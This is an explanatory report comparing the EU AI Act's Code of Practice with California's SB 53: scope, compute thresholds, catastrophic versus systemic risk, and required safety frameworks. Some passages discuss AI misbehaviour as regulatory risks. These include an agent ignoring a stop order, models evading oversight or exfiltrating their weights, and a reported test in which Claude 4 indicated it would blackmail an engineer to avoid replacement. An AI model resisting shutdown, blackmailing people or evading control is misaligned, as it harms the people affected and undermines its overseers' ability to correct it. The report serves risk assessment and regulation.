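# EU Code of Practice risk assessment and California SB 53 framework duties: where they overlap and where they differ

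## The two regimes and who they cover

Companies that build the most capable AI models are subject to two sets of safety rules. In the European Union, the AI Act, a regulation of June 2024, places duties on providers of these models, and a code of practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Both regimes require developers to describe in writing how they manage large-scale risks, report on each new model and tell a public authority about serious incidents.

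SB 53 is a statute that companies within its scope must obey. The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act underlying it is binding. The two regimes also define their scope differently, so a developer can fall under both, one, or neither.

### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. All providers of such models must produce technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Providers of models with *systemic risk* have much heavier duties. Under the current text, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital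 Omnibus on AI* (2026), a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Under Article 55, as condensed in INNOQ's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These clauses do not specify how much testing is enough or what a risk assessment must contain.

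The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter (here called the Code) is only for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. A company that signs it (a *signatory*) can use it to show compliance with Article 55.

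Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its own statement of objectives. Article 55(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, lets providers rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the regulator must start by assuming that the provider complies with its duties as far as the standard covers them. A code gives no such presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. In principle, then, the AI Office could find that a signatory had followed the Code throughout and still breached Article 55. That finding would be awkward, because the Commission and the AI Board,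 which is made up of member state representatives, have both confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Signatories know the standard they will be measured against. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

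Meta declined to sign the Code but remains fully bound by Article 55. Under Article 55(2), it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta therefore has to develop its own methods for evaluating models and judging risks, and persuade the Commission that they are adequate, without an agreed text to rely on. It can still use the Code's measures without signing.

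The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that withdrew would be in Meta's position. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to make a code more than voluntary by approving it through an implementing act (a binding measure that the Commission itself adopts) and giving it general validity across the Union. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, removed this power, according to the legislative tracker BILL. The amendment postponed duties in other parts of the AI Act, but the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it rolled back nothing already in force.

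### European dates and signatories

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that day, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to demand information or access to a model, began on 2 August 2026. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) quotes the Commission's promise to signatories that, during the year in between, which has now ended, the AI Office would treat those who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act.

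Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the Code of Practice. The European Commission listed 28 by April 2026 and 21 by 9 September 2026. Eight companies from the April list, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed in September, while AI Studio Delta had been added and the large developers all remained. The 21 signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

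Unlike the 21 full signatories, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Its commitments on systemic risk are the same as those of the other signatories.

### SB 53

The California law grew out of SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, including the ability to shut it down completely, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes, that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a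 false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report emphasized transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It argued that AI developers, like the tobacco companies that concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, know more than anyone else about the risks of their products, and that policymakers need access to that knowledge.

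Wiener's second bill, SB 53, follows that reasoning. The committee called its approach "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no particular standard for what they disclose and does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Its strictest substantive requirement is that the largest developers comply with the frameworks they have written for themselves, so how strict the law is for a given company depends a good deal on what that company has chosen to promise.

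Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's Attorney General could enforce it from that date, without the one-year wait that the AI Office had.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (broadly trained, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained such a model or has begun to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill addresses *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of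 a listed kind.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | None | Write it, publish it and comply with it |
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts: website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
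| Risk from the developer's own internal use | None | Regular summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to Cal OES | Report to Cal OES |
| Truthfulness | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management | The same, and none about compliance with its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle these risks, and notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |

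The lower tier is lighter than the table suggests, because the civil penalty in the Act applies only to large frontier developers.

### How much computing brings a model into scope

Both regimes use training computation as a proxy for a model's capability. The measure is practical because it is a single number that developers can estimate before training starts. Its weakness is that training methods improve. As the Assembly committee acknowledged, the computation needed to train a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall over time, and a fixed threshold would then miss models it should catch.

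The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and exceeding it creates only a presumption that a model is covered. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains in a comparison updated in July 2026 that the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the regulator may consider factors besides computation, including the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, results on capability tests, and market reach. One marker of market reach is having 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria.

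Officials cannot adjust California's 10^26 compute threshold to reflect a model's actual risk. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the scope by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and any change needs a new law. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which he signed, and the revenue test narrows the top tier further. The objection has less force against SB 53, though, because a disclosure law burdens companies less and is meant to achieve less.

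SB 53 explicitly counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a developer spends 8×10^25 operations on a base model and another 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^26 does. The AI Act's presumption is also based on cumulative training computation, so the main difference here is the size of the threshold.

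The definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, a small firm that modestly fine-tunes another company's frontier model falls outside this definition. Because the definition includes intended use, a developer that has started a training run and intends it to pass 10^26 operations is already a frontier developer, even if it has nothing to release yet.

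### Placing on the market and deploying

The central event under the AI Act is *placing on the market*, which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers a San Francisco company that offers its model to customers in Paris.

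Under SB 53, a developer *deploys* a frontier model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition is not limited to third parties in California and does not require commercial activity, but it excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

"Deployment" and "placing on the market" ordinarily cover the same releases. A public chatbot or a paid programming interface is both, if Europeans can use it. So is a free download of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, when a company offers it as part of its business. A developer that lends an unreleased model to an outside laboratory for safety testing has done neither, since the AI Act does not cover testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A "preview" for a few paying business customers is less clear, but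 if its main purpose is to let them use the model, the developer has deployed it, even if it calls the release a preview.

In the EU, "placing on the market" means the first supply of a model, so it happens only once, whereas deployment in California can happen repeatedly. Each deployment of a substantially modified version there requires a new transparency report, and a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial.

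### Four developers

As a first example, a company might have $2 billion in revenue and a single model, which took 3×10^25 operations to train and is on sale in Europe. That is three times the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission and, unless it obtains an exemption, meet all the duties of Article 55. It has no duties under SB 53, not even the short transparency report. Its revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the computing test. If it used a little over 7×10^25 more operations to train the model with reinforcement learning, it would become a large frontier developer.

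A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations falls into California's lower tier. It must publish basic facts about the model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't need a framework. If it offers the model in Europe, all of Article 55 applies, because the test for systemic risk has no revenue floor. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a parent with it. A start-up controlled by a large technology group is therefore a large frontier developer from the outset. An independent start-up whose revenue passes $500 million during 2026 becomes one in 2027.

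Both regimes apply in full to a company that trains a model with the same 2×10^26 operations, has $5 billion in revenue and serves customers in the EU. It must publish a California framework and, if it has signed the Code of Practice, also write a Safety and Security Framework for the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are roughly in this position, and the overlap between the two sets of documents matters most for companies like these.

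Finally, suppose this company never releases the model and only lets its own engineers write software with it. SB 53 does not count this as deployment, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report. Everything else in the right-hand column of the table still applies. The company's framework must cover its frontier models whether or not it releases them, and must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the regular summaries to Cal OES.

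Under EU law, the answer depends on where and how the engineers use the model. In the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which under the Act includes the provider's own use of it in the Union. Use in purely internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. So if engineers in the company's Dublin office work with a coding assistant built on the model, Article 55 probably applies. This is not certain, because the Commission draws the rule from Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but does not create duties by itself. If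 all the use takes place in California, it is hard to find any supply to the EU market.

The research exemption complicates the Dublin case. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before its release or entry into service. Writing everyday production software with a finished model does not look like research on that model. The exemption could more plausibly cover a model that staff use only to run experiments for its successor, but its wording does not settle the question.

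## Which risks must be assessed

SB 53 lists a few kinds of disaster and sets a minimum size for them. The Code requires every signatory to examine four named risks and search for others, and it sets no minimum size. METR (2026) describes the risks in scope as "somewhat different", which understates the difference for manipulation and discrimination, since SB 53 leaves both out.

### Catastrophic risk in California

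The California Legislature built its definition out of several conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material. The law sets no numerical threshold for either term, so a developer has to judge whether, say, a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of disaster is material. The risk must also arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Because storage counts, a developer has to consider what thieves could do with the weights of a model it has never released.

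The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. If a model helps a terrorist group with its own chemist get past one decisive obstacle, it has probably contributed materially, but translating a train timetable for the group would not count.

The harm must involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property losses. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 dead and 25 seriously injured would be enough. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a mid-2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Property includes intangible property, which could cover stolen trade secrets, but a fall in the value of equity does not count. If an autonomous cyberattack costs a listed company $300 million in stolen funds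 and ruined equipment and reduces its market value by $4 billion, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold.

All of this harm must come from a single incident, a term the Legislature did not define. Whether a risk is catastrophic therefore depends partly on how the harm is spread. A 1% chance of one attack that kills 2,000 people can be a catastrophic risk, with 20 expected deaths. A model that is certain to contribute to 500 deaths in separate incidents poses no catastrophic risk by doing so, even though the expected toll is 25 times as high.

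Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

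This list probably narrows the law more than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a hospital group uses a frontier model to sort emergency calls, and a fault in the model leads to 70 deaths in one night. That is enough deaths to meet the threshold, but the malfunction involves no weapon and no escape from control. It is also hard to call it murder or assault, which generally require a guilty state of mind, so the risk of such a failure is most likely not a catastrophic risk under the law.

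The Legislature also excluded three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that a model outputs, if the same information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so the definition excludes a lawful cyber operation by a US agency but not the same operation by a foreign government. The third is risk of harm that a model causes in combination with other software without materially contributing to it. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported in September that legislators had added the exemptions for public information, federal activity and equity losses to address opponents' concerns.

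The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines catastrophic risk separately, and its definition covers any foundation model, not only frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when raising a concern about one of the company's smaller models, even though the published framework need not cover that model.

### Systemic risk in the EU

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have an impact on the EU market, be able to spread along the value chain, and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Specificity is the hardest of the three to apply. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out three ways to read it.

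On the narrowest reading, a risk is specific only if its whole category, such as help with cyberattacks, is unique to the most advanced models. Older models can also help with cyberattacks, so this reading would leave the definition covering far fewer risks. On the widest reading, a risk is specific if it comes from any ability that advanced models have, such as producing text. This would include false statements and bias, but it fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as unique to the most advanced models. On a middle reading, a risk is specific if its combined probability and severity are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

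Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the comparison of levels is the best reading of current law. Oddly, this reading means that a serious danger does not count as a systemic risk if it is about equally serious in old and new models. A model can also stop posing a systemic risk because a competitor has released a better model, even though the harm the first model can do has not changed.

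They also ask what "impact on the Union market" means. If it means commercial loss, a violation of people's rights would count only through its economic effects. They favour a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights and rules that make it up, and point out that the definition names negative effects on fundamental rights as one source of market impact. The wording partly supports them, but they concede that it still treats market impact as something that must be shown separately.

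Appendix 1.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Ziosi, Zacherl et al., 2025) lists CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as *specified systemic risks*. Under Measure 2.1, every signatory must identify all four for each model and then analyse them, even if it expects the model to add little to any of them.

The same measure requires an open-ended search for further risks. The signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model, using five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents and concentration of power, as well as risks to privacy, public mental health, economic security, the environment and non-human welfare. It must also take account of incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar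 models, and information from the AI Office.

The signatory then examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list and decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must meet all three elements of the legal definition. Six other features count in favour of treating a risk as systemic: it grows with capability, grows with reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors do disproportionate harm. The signatory must carry out this search, though it may find no systemic risks beyond the four specified ones.

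### Where the lists meet

| Subject | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making it much easier to design, acquire, distribute or use weapons or related materials |
| Loss of control | The model evades the control of its developer or user | Humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
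| Cyberattacks | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them much easier for malicious actors |
| Other crime | Murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight | Not a specified risk |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
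| Anything else | Nothing | Whatever the open search identifies |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No figure |

The Code and SB 53 overlap most on CBRN weapons and loss of control, and an assessment that satisfies the Code on either risk should cover nearly all of what SB 53 requires for it. The Code's wording on weapons is broader. A model that raises thousands of amateurs to the level of a good undergraduate chemist could significantly lower the barriers to entry, which the Code covers, even if it gives nobody the expert-level assistance that SB 53 refers to. The Code also covers accidents, such as an unintended release from a laboratory.

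SB 53 and the Code word loss of control differently, which could matter for agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Suppose an agent ignores its user's order to stop and destroys $2 billion worth of industrial equipment, although the developer could have switched it off at any moment. The agent has evaded its user's control, which is enough under SB 53. Under the Code, someone could argue that this isn't loss of control because humans could still shut the model down. The better answer is that they had lost the ability to direct it *reliably*, but a developer can avoid the argument by treating evasion of the user's control and loss of the ability to shut the model down as separate written scenarios.

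### Cyberattacks under human direction

The Code and SB 53 overlap only partly on cyberattacks. For example, a criminal gang might use a frontier model to shut down hospital networks, killing more than 50 patients. Gang members choose the targets, read the model's reports and approve each step. The Code's description of cyber offence fits this case. SB 53 does not seem to cover it, because humans oversaw the attack throughout and the law does not require overseers to be well-meaning.

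There are two arguments that SB 53 covers the gang's case after all, but neither is strong. The first is that the Legislature cites AI-enabled hacking in its findings as an example of the dangers from malicious use and malfunction, and courts must construe the act liberally. Courts can read a condition broadly, but they can't ignore it. The second is that a model that obeys criminals against its developer's rules has evaded the developer's control. In this case, however, the gang got around the developer's safeguards, while the model did as its user told it.

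Summaries of the law sometimes omit the human oversight condition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives large-scale attacks on power grids or financial systems as an example of catastrophic risk without mentioning it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes it. The condition applies only to cyberattacks and the listed crimes, so if the same gang used the model to make a nerve agent, its close supervision of the model would make no difference.

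If the gang instead gives the model one instruction, to attack as many hospitals as it can, and leaves it to work for a week, SB 53 covers the cyberattack because it has no meaningful human oversight. Many cases between these two are unclear because the Legislature did not define "meaningful". For example, a gang member might glance at a summary once a day while the model picks every target and method.

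In practice the gap is narrower than these cases suggest, because a developer assesses what a model makes possible, not what one particular gang would do. If a model can carry out a whole attack unattended, someone may well let it, so the risk exists even if most criminals would supervise the model. The gap matters most for models that make skilled attackers much more effective but cannot finish an attack alone. Anthropic does not appear to rely on this gap, since it describes its published California framework as covering cyber offence in general, along with CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control.

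The EU's coverage of criminal misuse comes largely from the Code. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. A provider that has not signed the Code would have to work from the Act's general definition, though it would be hard to argue that this definition excludes large-scale cyberattacks.

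### Manipulation and harms that add up

Suppose an election campaign secretly uses a model to send millions of voters false messages, each fitted to the recipient's fears. Under the Code this is harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs through deception or personalised targeting, especially where people cannot reasonably detect it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover it, because nobody dies, no property is lost, and swaying voters is not among the three kinds of conduct the definition lists. Even if the messages set off a riot that killed 60 people, the definition would not apply unless the model had also escaped control or done something else on the list.

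SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits several risks that a committee analysis of the bill had raised with California's legislators. The analysis, by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a secret experiment in which chatbots posed as real people on Reddit to change users' minds, and warned that such exploitation at scale could undermine democratic institutions. It also covered bias, labour displacement and the concentration of the AI market.

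Small harms that add up are harder to classify. Suppose an agent, acting on a single command and without supervision, defrauds 80,000 pensioners of $15,000 each, a total of $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretences is on California's list, but it is unclear whether this is one incident or 80,000. One continuous operation with one cause looks like a single incident, whatever the number of victims. If thousands of unrelated fraudsters take the same total using copies of the same model over two years, their thefts do not look like a single incident.

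The Code has no single-incident condition, and a fraud that deceives a large population may count as harmful manipulation in either version. But the European definition also has limits. Suppose a model's false medical statements contribute to a few hundred deaths scattered over a year. SB 53 excludes this case for two separate reasons: the deaths don't result from a single incident, and they involve none of the conduct the law lists. In the EU, the open search should identify this risk, because the Code names public health as a type of risk and a tendency to "hallucinate" (state falsehoods confidently) as a possible source.

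The obstacle is then that the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4. If newer models make fewer such errors, the risk is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. The counterargument is that a better model's errors are more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues consider this a narrow argument at best. A signatory with evidence that users trust its newest model much more than older ones would have good reason to make it.

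### Weapons information that is already public

California's exclusion for public information applies only if a public source holds the information in "a substantially similar form". It covers a model that recites a passage on nerve agents from a textbook found in any library. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to explore how someone without training might create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour they had four candidate pathogens, methods for making them and the names of DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Much of this was presumably public somewhere, but a developer could not safely rely on the exclusion, because scattered papers are not substantially similar to an ordered plan from a model that also answers follow-up questions.

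The Code has no matching exclusion. The signatory asks whether the model significantly lowers the barriers to entry or increases the potential impact. In the case of the textbook passage it does neither, but the risk remains on the list with a low estimate.

The two regimes also compare the model with different things. California's exclusion applies only if the same information is available from a source other than a foundation model. If the only other source of the dangerous instructions is a rival's freely downloadable model, a developer in California cannot exclude the risk. In the EU, on the reading that compares risk levels, a risk would be less likely to count as systemic if less advanced models were equally dangerous. This matters less for CBRN weapons, which the signatory must analyse in any case, but it could still lower the signatory's estimate of the risk its own model adds.

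### Discrimination at scale

If thousands of employers sort job applications with products built on one model, and that model marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, SB 53 does not cover the harm, no matter how many people lose work.

In the EU, it is uncertain whether providers must assess the risk of discrimination. Discrimination is not one of the Code's four specified risks, but non-discrimination is among the examples signatories must draw on in the open search, and the Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues call this a fundamental-rights gap. They attribute it to a compromise between those who wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal concern for harms already affecting vulnerable people. They doubt that the open search will make providers take discrimination seriously.

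They nevertheless argue that large-scale discrimination meets the legal definition. Biased hiring and lending distort the labour and credit markets, which satisfies the market requirement even on a narrow reading. Their evidence that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities is mixed. Training with feedback can reduce open bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They add that the most advanced models are used more widely, so their biases do more damage. But wide use does not prove that the risk is specific to advanced capabilities. The definition makes that a separate requirement and treats reach as one way of affecting the market.

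A signatory could therefore conclude in good faith that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it would have to consider the question and record its reasons, preferably with measurements of bias in its newest and older models.

### Why the European list usually contains California's

A signatory that assesses risks from CBRN weapons, loss of control and cyber offence under the Code has already covered most of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's other conditions mostly narrow that definition. The Code is plainly also meant to cover incidents that kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion in property. Its requirement of an impact on the EU market could in theory exclude a disaster confined to California, but a test of whether a model can disable a power grid does not depend on where the grid is.

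Autonomous crime is the clearest exception. If an agent breaks into a company's network and demands a ransom, the Code covers it as cyber offence. Suppose instead that an executive gives an agent ordinary access to company email, and the agent finds compromising material and threatens to publish it unless the company transfers $1.5 billion. No cyberattack has taken place, and a threat is not obviously "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting". If the agent acted against its user's wishes, this is loss of control. If the user told it to raise money by any means and stopped watching, it may fall under none of the Code's four specified risks. The same may be true if a user tells a model to direct armed drones against a crowd and leaves it unsupervised. SB 53 expressly covers the first example as extortion and the second as murder.

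The threat of extortion has some basis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4, told that an engineer who was having an affair would soon replace it, indicated that it would blackmail him. A careful signatory should find such risks through the open search, since the Code mentions economic security, control of physical systems and "lawlessness" (a model's tendency to act without regard to legal duties). But the search depends on the signatory's judgement, and a company that relies only on the four specified risks could miss one that SB 53 names explicitly.

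SB 53's express mention of models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use is a smaller exception. The Code has no separate heading for this risk but covers its substance. It lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, includes deception under loss of control, and treats a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. It also requires the EU Framework to take account of models that the signatory is developing or using. The difference matters in practice for a model that a company uses only in California and never places on the EU market. European duties may not apply to that model at all, so a company that assesses only its European releases would miss it.

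### One register for both regimes

A company can keep a single risk register, a list of the risks it has identified and its assessment of each. It could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which takes the point of view of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. The register needs entries for the four specified risks and every further risk from the open search, along with the reasons for rejecting candidates such as discrimination. For California, it should have separate entries for autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft, and for models that get around oversight inside the company.

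Each scenario also needs a few facts that the Code does not require in this form: how much human oversight the model is under, whether the harm would come from one incident, how many people it would kill or seriously injure, and the property damage in dollars, excluding any fall in share prices. If the company relies on an exclusion, it should name the public source or federal activity. The company can then mark which scenarios are catastrophic risks. This work will also be useful outside California, since METR lists the same target risks for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

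California's numerical threshold can be only part of a systemic risk tier, the measurable level that a signatory uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code requires signatories to define tiers in terms of model capabilities and allows them to add estimates of risk. "More than 50 deaths" is not enough to define a tier because it describes an outcome rather than a capability. A signatory could define a tier as "the model can disable a regional power company's control network in a realistic test, without human help", and add that it expects a successful attack to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Code gives a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros as an example of a risk estimate.

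The Code does not set a $1 billion floor for European duties, and a risk of 30 deaths or €400 million in damage may be systemic. It is safer to define a tier by capability alone and to record beside it whether the scenario exceeds California's threshold. If the tier also depended on the damage estimate, a model could pass the test on the power network and remain below the tier because somebody in the company estimated the damage at $900 million.

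## What the framework document must contain

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, lists a regularly updated framework among four measures that recur across those rules.

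SB 53 and the EU Code both adopted this practice, but they use the document differently. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, lists ten topics. A large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, publish the description and comply with it. The section places few limits on what the approach may be. The EU Code itself contains most of a signatory's duties, in ten Commitments divided into Measures, and these duties apply whatever the signatory's Framework contains. The Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the signatory's processes, plus four specific items: trigger points for extra testing, rules for accepting risk, the allocation of responsibility and the procedure for updates.

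The EU duties are highly prescriptive and California's are higher-level, as the law firm Freshfields says. The framework documents differ less in this respect, because a signatory to the EU Code can save much of the detail for its Model Report.

The Code is not entirely clear about how much the high-level description must cover. METR takes it to mean Commitments 2 to 6, which run from identifying risks to securing the model. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests a wider reading, because it also counts measures under Commitments 1 and 7 to 10, including governance and incident reporting, as mitigations of systemic risk. The difference matters little for a company that is also subject to SB 53, because that law requires the company's framework to cover governance and incidents anyway.

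### The ten topics side by side

The numbers in the first column are those of section 22757.12(a). Topic 6 has two parts, which match the Code differently.

| California topic | European counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national, international and industry standards | None among the Framework's listed contents, though the document must be state of the art | No counterpart |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Measures 1.1 and 4.1: measurable tiers, with reasons | Same topic, more EU detail |
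| 3. Mitigations based on assessments | Measure 1.1 and Commitment 5: mitigations for each tier, robust against attack | Same topic, more EU detail |
| 4. Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Measure 4.2: proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Same topic, more EU detail |
| 5. Use of third parties | Appendix 3.5: independent external evaluations | Same topic, more EU detail |
| 6. Updating the framework | Measures 1.1 and 1.3: a description of the update process | Same content, though the rules for updating differ |
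| 6. Deciding when a model is "substantially modified" | None in the Framework; Measure 7.6 has a related test for Model Reports | No counterpart |
| 7. Security of unreleased weights | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4: a minimum attacker and a list of controls | Same topic, more EU detail |
| 8. Identifying and responding to incidents | Commitment 9: sources to search, facts to record, reports to file | Same topic, more EU detail |
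| 9. Internal governance | Measure 1.1 and Commitment 8: four defined responsibilities | Same topic, more EU detail |
| 10. Risk from internal use | Measures 1.1 and 4.2, Appendix 4.4 | Same content, but under no heading of its own |

### Thresholds, mitigations and the decision to proceed

Under SB 53, a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses how many to set and at what level, and the statute specifies only that they "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The Code gives its signatories less freedom. For each of the Code's four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable systemic risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

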